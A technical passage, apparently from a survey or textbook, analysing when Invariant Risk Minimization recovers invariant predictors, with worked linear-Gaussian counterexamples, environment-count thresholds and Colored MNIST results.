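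In this example, IRM does no better than ERM. When equal amounts of data from the two environments are pooled, the opposite relations of $u_2$ to the label cancel, so $u_2$ does not help predict the label. The pooled logistic regression is then exactly $2z_c+4u_1$. This predictor has the lowest pooled risk and is feasible, so IRM selects it too. IRM and ERM match exactly here because the example is symmetric. In general, the theorem guarantees only that some spurious predictor beats the invariant one, and the IRM solution may differ from both.

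No other objective could do better than IRM on these data alone, because the feature $u_1$ has the same relation to the label in both environments. The training data would look the same if $u_1$ were an invariant feature and only $u_2$ could ever change. In that case there would be a single spurious dimension, and $2z_c+4u_1$ would be the right answer. Choosing between these two possibilities requires another environment or an assumption about what can vary. For their related regression model, Zhou and colleagues give a sufficient condition for identifying the invariant features that requires at least $d_s+1$ environments, but they note that fewer can be enough if the spurious variation is lower-dimensional or has some other structure.

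### The affine hull of the means

When all environments have the same spurious variance $\sigma^2$, the surviving direction has a simple geometric meaning. The condition on $p$ then requires $p^\top\mu_e$ to be the same for every $e$, so $p$ must be perpendicular to every difference between two means. It is therefore perpendicular to their affine hull, the smallest flat that contains all of them. The best choice of $p$ points from the origin to the nearest point of the hull, and

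$$\rho_e=\frac{\text{distance from the origin to the affine hull of the means}}{\sigma}.$$

In the example, the hull for the first environment alone is the point $(2,1)$, at a distance of 2.24 from the origin. Adding the second environment makes the hull the vertical line through $(2,1)$ and $(2,-1)$, at a distance of 2, so the strength of the spurious feature falls only from 2.24 to 2. A third mean off that line would make the hull the whole plane, including the origin.

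Each new environment either enlarges the hull or leaves it unchanged, so the strength cannot increase. The hull of $E$ linearly independent means has dimension $E-1$ and does not contain the origin, so the strength stays above zero up to $E=d_s$.

But it may be only slightly above zero. Suppose the two spurious means are $(2,0.1)$ and $(-2,0.1)$. The strongly predictive feature $u_1$ reverses between the environments, and the hull is a horizontal line at a distance of 0.1 from the origin. The surviving predictor has log-odds $2z_c+0.2u_2$. It lowers the training error from 15.9% to 15.7%, and reversing the mean of $u_2$ to $-0.1$ raises the error to only 16.2%. By the theorem, this is a failure of IRM because the predictor is not the optimal invariant one, but in practice few people would notice. An environment in which the correlation reverses therefore helps much more than one in which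 it only weakens, even though both count as one environment.

For unequal variances, the same geometry applies after dividing each mean by its variance, where $\tilde\mu$ is the distance from the origin to the affine hull of the points $\mu_e/\sigma_e^2$. With the earlier means $(2,1)$ and $(2,-1)$, but a spurious variance of 2 in the second environment, the surviving direction becomes $p\approx(0.83,-0.55)$. Along it, the feature has mean 1.11 and variance 1 in the first environment, and mean 2.22 and variance 2 in the second. Its distribution differs between the environments, but it satisfies the IRM constraint, which only requires the best coefficient to be the same in both, and here that coefficient is 2.22. Together with the invariant feature, it gives error rates of 6.8% and 3.1% in the two environments, still far below the 15.9% of the invariant feature alone.

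A method that also compared error rates would detect this difference. Krueger and colleagues' risk extrapolation does this by penalizing the variance of the risk across environments, but Rosenfeld and colleagues show that it has similar problems. With equal variances, the surviving predictor has the same risk in every training environment, so the penalty is zero at any weight. With unequal variances, one can choose $p$ so that $p^\top\mu_e$ is proportional to $\sigma_e$ instead of $\sigma_e^2$. The feature $p^\top z_e$ is then equally strong in every training environment, and a classifier based on it alone has the same error rate in each.

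### Predictors that use only spurious features

Theorem 5.1 requires only that the spurious predictor have lower risk, by any margin. Rosenfeld and colleagues recognize that this leaves a possible defence of IRM, because its solution might use a little spurious information and otherwise stay close to the optimal invariant predictor. The example with means $(2,0.1)$ and $(-2,0.1)$ is such a case. Theorem 5.3 shows that IRM's solution can be much worse than this.

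Suppose again that $E\le d_s$ and that the spurious means are linearly independent. Then there is a feasible predictor that uses only spurious features and has a lower error rate than the optimal invariant predictor in every environment where

$$\rho_e>\rho_c\qquad\text{and}\qquad 2\rho_e\,\rho_c\ge|\beta_0| .$$

The spurious predictor is the one from Lemma C.2 with its invariant part removed. It is still feasible because the best classifier on $p^\top z_e$ alone is $2\tilde\mu\,p^\top z_e+\beta_0$ in every environment.

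The first condition requires the surviving spurious feature to be stronger than all the invariant features combined. In the main example it is twice as strong, and the purely spurious predictor has an error rate of 2.3%, compared with 15.9% for the invariant predictor.

The second condition limits how unbalanced the classes can be. Rosenfeld and colleagues call it effectively trivial, and in the example it fails only if more than 98.2% of the labels belong to one class. The conclusion holds without this condition. Their proof uses it because they compare the error terms of the two classes separately, and this comparison can fail when the classes are very unbalanced. One can avoid this comparison by shrinking the stronger feature and adding noise until it is as strong as the weaker one. Noise cannot improve the best achievable error rate, so the original stronger feature is at least as good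 as the weaker one, and a direct calculation shows that it is strictly better for any class frequencies.

Theorem 5.3 shows that low training risk among feasible predictors does not indicate invariance, since a predictor with no invariant content can have lower risk than the one IRM is supposed to find. The theorem doesn't imply that IRM discards the invariant features. The predictor that uses both kinds of features is also feasible and has lower risk than the purely spurious one, so IRM would choose it.

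### How strong the survivor is in high dimensions

Since $\tilde\mu$ depends on all the means and variances, Rosenfeld and colleagues used simulations to see how often the first condition holds. For each number of spurious dimensions, they drew a base vector $b$ from a standard Gaussian to represent a correlation shared by all environments, then drew each environment's mean from $\mathcal N(b,4I)$. They gave all environments the same variance, computed the strength $\rho_e$ for increasing numbers of environments and repeated this 20 times. They compared $\rho_e$ with $\sqrt{d_c}$, which is roughly the strength of the invariant features if their means also come from a standard Gaussian.

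With unit variance, the strength of the spurious feature closely tracked $\sqrt{d_s-E}$. The feature remained stronger than the invariant ones until $E$ reached approximately $d_s-\sigma_e^2d_c$, which is close to the threshold when the data have many more spurious than invariant dimensions.

The affine hull explains the square root, although the paper doesn't give the calculation. In each coordinate, the average of the $E$ means has variance $1+4/E$, of which 1 comes from the shared base and $4/E$ from what remains of the environment-specific noise. The distance to the hull is the length of the part of this average that is perpendicular to the hull, and $d_s-E+1$ dimensions are left for that part. The expected squared strength at unit variance is therefore

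$$\left(1+\frac4E\right)(d_s-E+1),$$

which is close to $d_s-E$ when both $E$ and $d_s-E$ are large.

The same calculation shows how much depends on the shared base vector. Without it, the 1 in the first bracket disappears. For $d_s=100$, the square root of the expected squared strength is:

| Environments | With the shared base | Without the shared base |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.3 | 6.0 |
| 50 | 7.4 | 2.0 |
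| 90 | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Five invariant features would have a strength of about 2.2. By this measure, the spurious feature is stronger up to 96 environments with the shared base, but only up to 44 without it. Rosenfeld and colleagues stress that the noise in each environment's mean was much larger than the shared bias. That is true of any single environment, but the noise averages out over many environments and the bias doesn't. A shared bias is probably the realistic case, because worrying correlations, such as grass behind cows, point the same way in most collected data. Still, the finding that about $d_s-d_c$ environments are needed to weaken the spurious predictor depends on including a shared bias. It also depends on making each spurious feature about as informative as each invariant one, which gives the spurious side an advantage from the start when $d_s$ is large.

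With the shared base, the spurious predictor's typical strength is still about 1 at $E=d_s$, the largest $E$ for which the theorem guarantees that such a predictor survives. Its strength therefore doesn't shrink to zero as the number of environments approaches the threshold.

### Spurious features with arbitrary covariances

So far, the spurious features in an environment have all had the same variance and no correlation with each other given the label. Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, allow every environment to have its own covariance matrix $\Sigma_e$. One might expect this to help, because the environments then differ in many more ways. It doesn't help IRM. If $E\le d_s$ and the means are linearly independent, there is still a non-zero weight vector $t$ with

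$$t^\top\Sigma_e\,t=t^\top\mu_e\qquad\text{for every training environment } e,$$

and the best coefficient on the feature $t^\top z_e$ is then 2 in all of them. Adding the invariant features gives a feasible predictor with lower risk than the optimal invariant one, for the same reason as before.

These equations are quadratic, and when the matrices $\Sigma_e$ differ, one can't reduce them to linear ones as in Lemma C.1, so Chen and colleagues use geometry. The solutions of each equation form an ellipsoid that passes through the origin, where it is perpendicular to $\mu_e$. In two dimensions, two ellipses pass through the origin in different directions, so one enters the other there. Because it is a closed curve, it must come out again, and this second crossing is the required $t$. For the means $(2,1)$ and $(2,-1)$ with unit variances, the ellipses are circles and the second crossing is at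 $(2,0)$, which gives the familiar $4u_1$. In higher dimensions, the proof uses a theorem from differential topology to show that, for almost all covariance matrices, the ellipsoids have an even number of common points. The origin is one, so there must be another, and a continuity argument covers the remaining matrices.

Chen and colleagues also prove that high training accuracy can guarantee failure in their test environments, where the spurious means have the opposite sign from those in training. Let $\sigma_{\min}$ be the smaller of the standard deviations of the invariant and spurious features (for general covariances, a lower bound on the spurious ones). If a linear classifier without an intercept has an accuracy of at least $F(2\|\mu_c\|/\sigma_{\min})$ in every training environment, its error rate is at least 50% in every one of these test environments. The invariant features can supply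 at most half of the margin that such accuracy requires, so the spurious features must supply the rest, and after the reversal they at least cancel the invariant contribution. In the two-environment example, the threshold is 97.7%. The predictor that uses both kinds of features has a training accuracy of 98.7%, so its error rate must be at least 50% when the spurious means reverse.

### Two environments that were enough

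Recent experiments with text show that IRM can work with very few environments even when the data has many dimensions, despite the discouraging simulations. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, trained linear classifiers on 768-dimensional text features from a frozen language model. They built two training environments with a deliberate shortcut. In one version, they inserted a word that agreed with the label 70% of the time in one environment, 90% in the other, and never in the test data. They tested three ways of producing the shortcut on each of three datasets. IRMv1 beat ERM on the reversed test data in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, but lost 2.2 to 11.7 points on data that resembled the training set.

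This is consistent with the lower bound. Text features are not Gaussian, so the theorem applies only loosely, but each experiment had one designed shortcut, and two environments outnumber one spurious dimension. The 768 dimensions of the observation matter as little here as $d$ does in the linear-Gaussian model. The test data reversed only the shortcut whose strength had varied in training. A second shortcut that agreed with the label equally often in both environments would be the counterpart of $u_1$, and the invariance penalty would not penalize the classifier for using it.

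## What changes once environments outnumber spurious dimensions

With $d_s$ or fewer environments, IRM can prefer a predictor that uses spurious features. Rosenfeld and colleagues also study the case $E>d_s$ in the same linear-Gaussian model, assuming that the environments meet two non-degeneracy conditions. They prove (Theorem 5.1, first part) that if a linear representation $\Phi(x)=Az_c+Bz_e$ is feasible with a final classifier $\hat\beta\neq0$, then $B=0$. The predictor then uses only invariant features and has the same risk in every environment, including new ones.

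Corollary 5.2 states that, for both logistic loss and error rate, the optimal invariant predictor is the global minimum of the IRM problem if and only if $E>d_s$. The corollary doesn't repeat the non-degeneracy conditions, but it depends on them, because copying one environment many times raises $E$ without adding information. The conditions are also a problem at $E=d_s+1$, the smallest number of environments the corollary allows.

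### The two conditions and the proof

More than $d_s$ vectors in a $d_s$-dimensional space are always linearly dependent, so at least one spurious mean is a weighted sum of the others, $\mu_e=\sum_i\alpha_i^e\mu_i$. The first condition, numbered (9) in the paper, is that for any such weights

$$\sum_i\alpha_i^e\neq1 .$$

In other words, no mean lies in the affine hull of the others. Condition (10) involves the variances and requires the ratio

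$$\frac{\sigma_e^2-\sum_i\alpha_i^e\sigma_i^2}{1-\sum_i\alpha_i^e}$$

to differ between at least two environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues describe both conditions as lax, because the environments that violate them should have measure zero.

The ratio comes from the proof of Lemma C.3. Given the label, the features $Az_c+Bz_e$ are Gaussian with mean $y(A\mu_c+B\mu_e)$ and covariance $\sigma_c^2AA^\top+\sigma_e^2BB^\top$. The best coefficients are twice the inverse covariance times the mean, so $\hat\beta$ is the best classifier in environment $e$ when

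$$(\sigma_c^2AA^\top+\sigma_e^2BB^\top)\hat\beta=2A\mu_c+2B\mu_e .$$

Move everything that depends on the environment to the left:

$$\sigma_e^2BB^\top\hat\beta-2B\mu_e=2A\mu_c-\sigma_c^2AA^\top\hat\beta .$$

The right-hand side is the same vector in every environment. Call it $v$.

Now take an environment whose mean is a weighted sum of the others and substitute that sum for $\mu_e$. The terms with $B\mu_i$ can be replaced using the same equation for the other environments, which leaves

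$$\Big(\sigma_e^2-\sum_i\alpha_i^e\sigma_i^2\Big)BB^\top\hat\beta=\Big(1-\sum_i\alpha_i^e\Big)v .$$

The bracket on the right is nonzero by condition (9), so we can divide by it. This gives $v$ as $BB^\top\hat\beta$ times the ratio from condition (10). Neither $v$ nor $BB^\top\hat\beta$ depends on the environment, so if two environments have different ratios, both vectors must be zero. The equation before last then reduces to $B\mu_e=0$ for every environment. Since the means span the whole spurious space, $B=0$.

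### Why the threshold can be one higher

The proof relies on condition (10), which never holds when $E=d_s+1$. The paper does not contain the following calculations.

If all environments have the same spurious variance, the theorem's conclusion is still correct. Subtracting the equations for two environments gives $B(\mu_e-\mu_{e'})=0$. When $d_s+1$ means are in general position, their differences span all $d_s$ directions, and so $B=0$. The ratio equals the common variance in every environment, which violates condition (10), but this argument doesn't need it. (The rank condition of Zhou and colleagues from 2026 also concerns the differences between the means.)

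With unequal variances there is a real gap. For $d_s+1$ means in general position, there is only one set of numbers $c_i$, up to a common factor, with $\sum_ic_i\mu_i=0$. Every way of writing one mean in terms of the others is a rearrangement of this equation. Whichever mean we isolate, the ratio comes out as

$$t=\frac{\sum_ic_i\sigma_i^2}{\sum_ic_i},$$

so it can't differ between environments.

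This shows only that the proof fails, but the conclusion can fail too. Take one invariant feature with mean 1 and variance 1, one spurious feature and balanced classes. The spurious feature has mean 1 and variance 1 in the first training environment, and mean 1.5 and variance 3 in the second. The ratio is $-3$ for both. Now consider the representation

$$\Phi=(2+\sqrt7)\,z_c+z_e\approx4.646\,z_c+z_e .$$

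Its mean is 5.646 in the first environment and 6.146 in the second, and its variance is 22.58 and 24.58. Twice the mean divided by the variance is 0.5 both times, so the same classifier is optimal in both environments. The resulting predictor beats the invariant one in training:

| Log-odds | Error, environment 1 | Error, environment 2 | Error if the spurious mean is $-1$ (variance 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
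| $2z_c$ | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| $2.32z_c+0.5z_e$ | 11.7% | 10.8% | 22.2% |

Its logistic loss is also lower. There are two environments and one spurious dimension, so by Corollary 5.2 the optimal invariant predictor should be the global minimum, but it isn't.

The constraint doesn't exclude the spurious predictor because two errors cancel. A log-odds score has the right size when its variance is twice its mean for positive labels. The term $2.32z_c$ is overconfident because its variance exceeds twice its mean by 0.75. The term $0.5z_e$ is underconfident because its variance falls short of twice its mean by 0.75 in both environments. The classifier can't correct each error because the representation $\Phi$ outputs only the sum of the two terms. If $\Phi$ output $z_c$ and $z_e$ separately, the classifier could correct both errors, and the constraint would exclude the predictor. A more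 flexible final classifier wouldn't help, because the probability of the label given $\Phi$ is the same in both environments.

Two environments are still enough when their variances differ only slightly. If the means stay at 1 and 1.5 and the first variance at 1, the second variance can be anything below $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. Above that, IRM selects a predictor that uses the spurious feature, so the failure is not confined to a set of measure zero.

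In general, $d_s+1$ environments with means in general position determine a unique function $\sigma^2=t+g^\top\mu$ that gives each environment's variance from its mean. Here $t$ is the ratio from condition (10), and $g$ measures how steeply the variance changes with the mean. A feasible predictor that uses spurious features exists if and only if

$$g\neq0\qquad\text{and}\qquad t\le\tfrac14\,\rho_c^2\,\|g\|^2 ,$$

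where $\rho_c$ is again the strength of the invariant features. If $g\ne0$ and $t$ is zero or negative, at least one such predictor has a lower risk than the optimal invariant predictor in every training environment.

A value of $t\le0$ is possible only if some combination of spurious features correlates with the label in the same direction in every training environment, as grass does with cows. If the means surround the origin, $t$ is a weighted average of the variances and is therefore positive. A spurious predictor then remains possible only if the variance changes steeply with the mean.

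### When one more environment is enough

A further environment closes the gap in almost all cases. Let $b^\top$ be a row of $B$. The corresponding row of the feasibility equation has the form

$$p\,\sigma_e^2-2\,b^\top\mu_e=\text{constant},$$

with a number $p$ that doesn't depend on the environment. If $b\neq0$, this is the equation of a hyperplane in the $(d_s+1)$-dimensional space of means and variances, and all the points $(\mu_e,\sigma_e^2)$ must lie on it. If the points lie on no common hyperplane, every row of $B$ is therefore zero. This takes at least $d_s+2$ environments, and $d_s+2$ points drawn from a continuous distribution satisfy it with probability one.

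In the example, the two environments lie on the line $\sigma^2=4\mu-3$. A third environment with mean 2 and variance 5 is on the same line, so $0.5$ remains the best coefficient on $\Phi$ and the constraint still allows the spurious predictor. If the third environment instead has mean 2 and variance 2, it is off the line and the constraint removes the spurious predictor.

The hyperplane condition also avoids a problem with condition (9). Any $d_s+2$ points in $d_s$ dimensions are affinely dependent, so at least one mean lies in the affine hull of the others. Read literally, condition (9) therefore fails whenever $E\ge d_s+2$. Condition (10) fails at $E=d_s+1$, so no set of more than $d_s$ environments can meet both. Rosenfeld and colleagues presumably meant general position in the usual sense, where only subsets of up to $d_s+1$ means must be affinely independent. With that reading, the theorem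 holds for typical environments when $E\ge d_s+2$.

The exact threshold in this model is therefore $d_s+1$ environments if the variances are equal, and either $d_s+1$ or $d_s+2$ if they are not, depending on their values. The lower bound for $E\le d_s$ is unaffected. A difference of one environment hardly matters with 100 spurious dimensions, but it matters a lot with one spurious dimension and two environments, which is the design of the best-known experiments.

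### Comparison with the original count

The general-position theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues requires more than $d-r+d/r$ environments. To compare the two counts, suppose that the observation has no redundant dimensions, so $d=d_c+d_s$, and that the representation has the ideal rank $r=d_c$. The requirement becomes

$$E>d_s+1+\frac{d_s}{d_c}.$$

Rosenfeld and colleagues give $d_s+d_s/d_c$ for the right-hand side, which is too low by one. Correcting this strengthens their point that the older condition is stricter.

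| $d_c$ | $d_s$ | General position at rank $d_c$ | Gaussian model, equal variances | Gaussian model, any variances (typical case) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| 10 | 10 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| 5 | 95 | 116 | 96 | 97 |

The gap between the two counts is small unless the spurious features greatly outnumber the invariant ones or the observation has many redundant dimensions. Redundant dimensions raise only the older count.

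The newer theorem also covers every feasible linear representation with a non-zero classifier, whatever its rank, so it applies to whatever IRM returns.

These improvements depend on a much more specific model. In the Gaussian model, $d_s+1$ numbers completely determine an environment, so $d_s+2$ environments are enough to rule out any common pattern.

### A test with six spurious dimensions

Rosenfeld and colleagues checked the threshold on simulated data from their own model, with three invariant and six spurious features and balanced classes. They chose the parameters so that the invariant features gave an accuracy of 71.9%, while the spurious features allowed 99.8% on data that resembled the training set. Finding the invariant predictor would therefore require IRM to lose almost 28 percentage points of training accuracy.

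They trained IRM with increasing numbers of environments in five runs, each with different spurious parameters and new training data. They then tested the predictors on new environments from the same distribution, both unchanged and with all the spurious means negated, which reversed every spurious correlation.

With up to six environments, IRM did about as well as ERM on both tests, so it failed badly when the correlations reversed. Beyond six, its accuracy under reversal rose sharply and approached that of the optimal invariant predictor. A count based on $d_s=6$ explains this jump much more easily than general position, which would require ten environments at rank 3.

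The experiment is less informative about whether the threshold is seven or eight. The paper describes how the means were drawn but doesn't state whether the variances differed. Even if they did, seven environments would be enough for some parameter values.

In some runs IRM found the invariant solution with only six environments, although the theorem implies that a spurious predictor with lower risk exists in that case. Rosenfeld and colleagues conjecture that IRM succeeded in these runs because the optimizer missed the spurious predictor. At $E=d_s$ that predictor is a single point, whereas with fewer environments it belongs to a larger subspace that is easier to find.

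Throughout, training often collapsed to the ERM solution unless the penalty weight $\lambda$ and the learning rate were carefully tuned. The results come from a single setting that worked reasonably well in all five runs. A practitioner with only training environments would struggle to find such a setting, because the ERM solution has lower training error.

### The same count for a different constraint

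Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, reach the count $E>d_s$ with a simpler proof by changing the constraint. IRM asks for the average label given the predictor's output to match across environments. They reverse the roles and ask for the average output given the label to match. The practical version of their method, MRI-v1, minimizes the training risk subject to the weaker requirement that

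$$\mathbb E_e[o\,y]\ \text{ is the same in every training environment,}$$

where $o$ is the output of the predictor.

For a linear predictor $o=w_c^\top z_c+w_s^\top z_e$, the invariant part contributes the same amount to $\mathbb E_e[oy]$ in every environment if the joint distribution of $z_c$ and $y$ is fixed. The constraint therefore requires $w_s^\top\mathbb E_e[z_ey]$ to be the same in every environment too. Theorem 5.1 of their paper shows that $w_s=0$ if $E>d_s$ and the vectors $\mathbb E_e[z_ey]$ are in general position. This is because $w_s$ must be orthogonal to the differences between these vectors, which span all $d_s$ spurious directions.

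This result has no gap at $d_s+1$ environments, because it does not depend on the variances. In the Gaussian counterexample above, $\mathbb E_e[z_ey]$ is 1 in one environment and 1.5 in the other, so the constraint forces the weight on the spurious feature to zero. The result also does not require Gaussian data or binary labels. With $d_s$ or fewer environments, the differences in $\mathbb E_e[z_ey]$ between environments span at most $d_s-1$ directions, so some spurious direction always satisfies the constraint.

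In return, MRI-v1 needs a stronger assumption. Huh and Baidya state that the distributions of the label and of the invariant features must be the same in all environments. The two-input example that opens the IRM paper violates this, since the variances of the cause and of the label double from one environment to the other. For the correct predictor, $\hat Y=X_1$, $\mathbb E_e[oy]$ is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so it fails MRI-v1's constraint. Only multiples of $X_2-2X_1$ satisfy the constraint, and because $X_2-2X_1$ is uncorrelated with $Y$, MRI-v1 ends up predicting zero for every input, while IRM solves the example.

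### Failures that more environments don't fix

In the Gaussian counterexample, a third environment is usually enough to remove the spurious predictor. But Kamath and colleagues found a problem in which no number of environments helps, because a spurious predictor satisfies the linear form of the IRM constraint in every possible environment.

Their problem has a label $Y$ that is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and two inputs that are noisy copies of it. The invariant input $X_1$ has the wrong sign with probability $\alpha$ in every environment. The spurious input $X_2$ has the wrong sign with probability $\beta_e$, which varies by environment. There is one spurious feature, and any two values of $\beta_e$ completely determine which predictors are feasible. Two environments are therefore enough to ensure that a predictor feasible in training is feasible in every environment.

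For a linear predictor $w_1X_1+w_2X_2$ with squared error, write $a=1-2\alpha$ and $b_e=1-2\beta_e$ for the correlations of the two inputs with the label. The feasibility condition is

$$w_1^2+w_2^2+2ab_e\,w_1w_2=aw_1+b_ew_2 .$$

Subtract the equations for two environments, and what remains is $2aw_1w_2=w_2$. One possibility is $w_2=0$, which leads to the zero predictor and to the invariant predictor $aX_1$. The other is $w_1=1/(2a)$, which gives

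$$w_2=\pm\sqrt{\tfrac12-\tfrac1{4a^2}} .$$

These two additional predictors exist when $a^2>\tfrac12$, which means $\alpha$ is below 0.146 or above 0.854. They don't depend on $\beta_e$, so they are feasible in every environment. The first version of the paper found these solutions numerically, and Léon Bottou, a co-author of IRM, later supplied this derivation.

Kamath and colleagues use $\alpha=0.1$ and train on environments with $\beta_e=0.2$ and $0.25$. The test environment has $\beta_e=0.9$, which reverses the spurious correlation. The losses are half the mean squared error:

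| Method | Predictor | Loss at $\beta_e=0.2$ | Loss at $\beta_e=0.25$ | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | $0.69X_1+0.25X_2$ | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, unrestricted classifier | $0.8X_1$ | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM, linear classifier | $0.63X_1+0.33X_2$ | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| none | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

IRM with a linear classifier puts more weight on the spurious input than ERM does and has a higher test loss. Adding any number of environments with $\beta_e$ below 0.28 does not change this. IRM returns to the invariant predictor only if the average $\beta_e$ is between about 0.29 and 0.71, where $X_2$ carries little information on average.

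Raising the penalty weight $\lambda$ in IRMv1 makes this worse. At $\lambda=0$ the method is ERM, and as $\lambda$ grows its solution moves towards the spurious predictor in the third row. Someone who responded to poor results on a new environment by enforcing invariance more strictly would increase the reliance on $X_2$.

The cause is the restriction to linear final classifiers, which test only whether the predictions have the right overall scale. When $X_1=1$ and $X_2=-1$, the predictor outputs 0.29 in both environments, but the average label is 0.38 in one and 0.50 in the other. An unrestricted classifier could adjust for this, so the unrestricted constraint rejects the predictor. Two environments are enough for the unrestricted constraint to rule out everything except the zero predictor and $0.8X_1$.

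This is consistent with the theorem for the Gaussian model, where a linear classifier on linear features is the best of all classifiers. The same failure also appears with logistic loss, at $\alpha=0.05$ and training values of $\beta_e=0.1$ and $0.2$, so it isn't specific to squared error.

Huh and Baidya found the same four solutions in a regression problem with one invariant feature, one spurious feature and two environments. The label and both features are angles. The invariant feature equals the label with probability 0.75 and is otherwise random. The spurious feature equals the label with probability 1 in one training environment and 0.8 in the other. The feasibility equation is the one above with $a=0.75$, just over the cutoff of 0.707.

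One of the spurious solutions, with weights of 0.67 and 0.24, has an average squared error of 0.29 in training, against 0.44 for the invariant predictor. In a test environment where the spurious feature is random, its error rises to 0.50, while the invariant predictor's stays at 0.44. Gradient descent on the penalized objective did not reach the invariant solution from most starting points, whereas MRI-v1 reached it from all of them.

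Even the unrestricted form of IRM can pick the wrong predictor when several are truly invariant. Kamath and colleagues construct a family of environments with two inputs. In every environment, the average label is $0.3X_1$ given $X_1$ and $0.3X_2$ given $X_2$, and no feasible predictor uses both inputs. The loss of $0.3X_1$ is always 0.47, while the loss of $0.3X_2$ is $0.47+0.09\theta_e$, where $\theta_e$ controls how often $X_2$ is zero. If $\theta_e$ is negative in all training environments, IRM selects $0.3X_2$, although its loss can approach 0.50 in other environments, which is no better than always predicting zero. This can't happen in the Gaussian model, because the joint distribution of the invariant features and the label is fixed.

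### Colored MNIST

The experiment that made IRM known is an image version of the two-bit problem. Arjovsky and colleagues took the MNIST digits and labelled 0 to 4 as 0 and 5 to 9 as 1. They flipped 25% of the labels at random, so that no classifier based on shape could exceed 75% accuracy. Finally, they coloured the images red or green so that colour agreed with the label for 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

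| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant model | 75% | 75% |

The experiment has two environments for one spurious dimension, because colour is a single binary feature whose relation to the label changes. The result is consistent with a threshold that depends on $d_s$, but the experiment does not test how the required number of environments grows with $d_s$. This limits what the result shows about images in general, although it is often taken as evidence that two environments are enough for them.

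The parameters also happen to be favourable. With 25% label noise, the invariant feature has a correlation of $a=0.5$ with the label, which is below the cutoff of 0.707, so the additional linear solutions don't exist for squared error. They return when the label noise is reduced to 10%, even though one would expect less noise to make the problem easier.

Kamath and colleagues reran the experiment to see whether the failure also occurs in neural networks. They noted that the original study had selected the IRM settings using performance on the test environment as well as the training environments, which gave IRM a large advantage over ERM. They therefore trained 100 networks per method with random settings and squared error. On the original problem, IRMv1 still clearly beat ERM in test loss. But the network with the best training objective was notably worse on the test data than always predicting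 zero.

With the counterexample's 10% label noise, IRMv1 lost its advantage over ERM and did about equally well. The theory predicts that IRMv1 should do worse than ERM here. That pattern became clearer with a network that processed shape and colour separately, which is closer to the two-bit problem.

The choice of optimizer matters as much as the settings. When Huh and Baidya trained IRMv1 on the original problem with a large fixed penalty weight, it reached a test accuracy of only 23%, and its loss matched that of a network that outputs zero for every image. With an augmented Lagrangian method, which adjusts the weight of each constraint during training and so doesn't need a huge penalty, accuracy rose to 66%. MRI-v1 reached 63% with the fixed penalty and 65% with the augmented Lagrangian. Both methods used the same two environments, so the environment count doesn't explain the difference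 in IRMv1's results.

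## Environments that repeat or nearly repeat one another

A hospital that splits its records at random into ten files still has effectively one environment. The theorems on environment counts exclude such cases by assuming that the environments are in general position. Without that assumption, the relevant count is the number of independent directions in which the environments differ. For the penalized method IRMv1, the size of the differences also matters.

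### Mixtures add no constraint

Suppose a new environment $m$ draws each example from existing environment $e$ with probability $\pi_e$. Risk is an average loss, so the risk of any predictor in $m$ is the weighted sum $\sum_e\pi_eR^e$ of its risks in the existing environments. Now take a representation $\Phi$ and a classifier $w$ that is optimal on top of it in every existing environment. For any other classifier $\bar w$,

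$$R^m(\bar w\circ\Phi)=\sum_e\pi_eR^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \ge\ \sum_e\pi_eR^e(w\circ\Phi)=R^m(w\circ\Phi).$$

So $w$ is also optimal in the mixture, and the new environment excludes no feasible predictor. This holds for any loss and any kind of data, linear or not. Adding the mixture can still change which feasible predictor has the lowest total risk, because it gives some environments more weight.

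Random splits and reweightings are mixtures of existing environments, so they don't count as new ones. Completely shuffled environments all share one distribution, so IRM reduces to ERM.

Partial shuffling is a more interesting case. Suppose two hospitals of equal size exchange a fraction $\varepsilon$ of their records. If $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the gradients of the two original risks with respect to $w$, then optimality in both new files requires

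$$(1-\varepsilon)g_1+\varepsilon g_2=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad \varepsilon g_1+(1-\varepsilon)g_2=0.$$

Unless $\varepsilon=\tfrac12$, this forces $g_1=g_2=0$, so for convex risks the exact constraint is as strict as it was before the exchange. But if both hospitals have the same label frequencies, the exchange multiplies the difference between their spurious means by $1-2\varepsilon$, which leaves a tenth of it at $\varepsilon=0.45$.

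Arjovsky and colleagues warn that splitting a dataset on some variable, instead of at random, can produce diverse environments but may also introduce spurious correlations and destroy the invariance. This happens in their two-input example if the environment with $\sigma^2=10$ is split by the sign of $X_2$, the effect of the label. The average label given $X_1$ is higher than $X_1$ where $X_2$ is positive and lower where it is negative, so the rule $\hat Y=X_1$ is no longer optimal in either half. The ordinary regression on both inputs, $0.091X_1+0.909X_2$, remains optimal in both, so this spurious predictor now satisfies the invariance constraint.

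Splitting on $X_1$ would keep the invariant rule feasible but wouldn't rule out the spurious one. Any split that depends only on the inputs doesn't change the average label given all the inputs. If the model can represent that average, the ERM predictor stays feasible, and it has the lowest risk. A useful split needs information from outside the inputs, such as the place or time of data collection.

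### Counting the directions of change

Zhou and colleagues study a regression model in which the environments differ only in a vector $\mu_e$, where $e$ is the environment. The invariant features are standard Gaussian in every environment, and the label $Y$ is a linear function of them plus Gaussian noise. The spurious features are $\mu_eY$ plus standard Gaussian noise. The classification model of Rosenfeld and colleagues has the same form, so $\mu_e$ can stand for the spurious mean in both.

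Zhou and colleagues define the environment-difference matrix

$$\mathcal F=\sum_{e<e'}(\mu_e-\mu_{e'})(\mu_e-\mu_{e'})^\top .$$

For a unit vector $u$ in the spurious space, $u^\top\mathcal F u$ sums the squared difference in $u^\top\mu_e$ over all pairs of environments. It is zero exactly when every environment has the same spurious mean along $u$. The rank of $\mathcal F$ is therefore the number of independent directions in which the spurious means differ, which equals the dimension of their affine hull.

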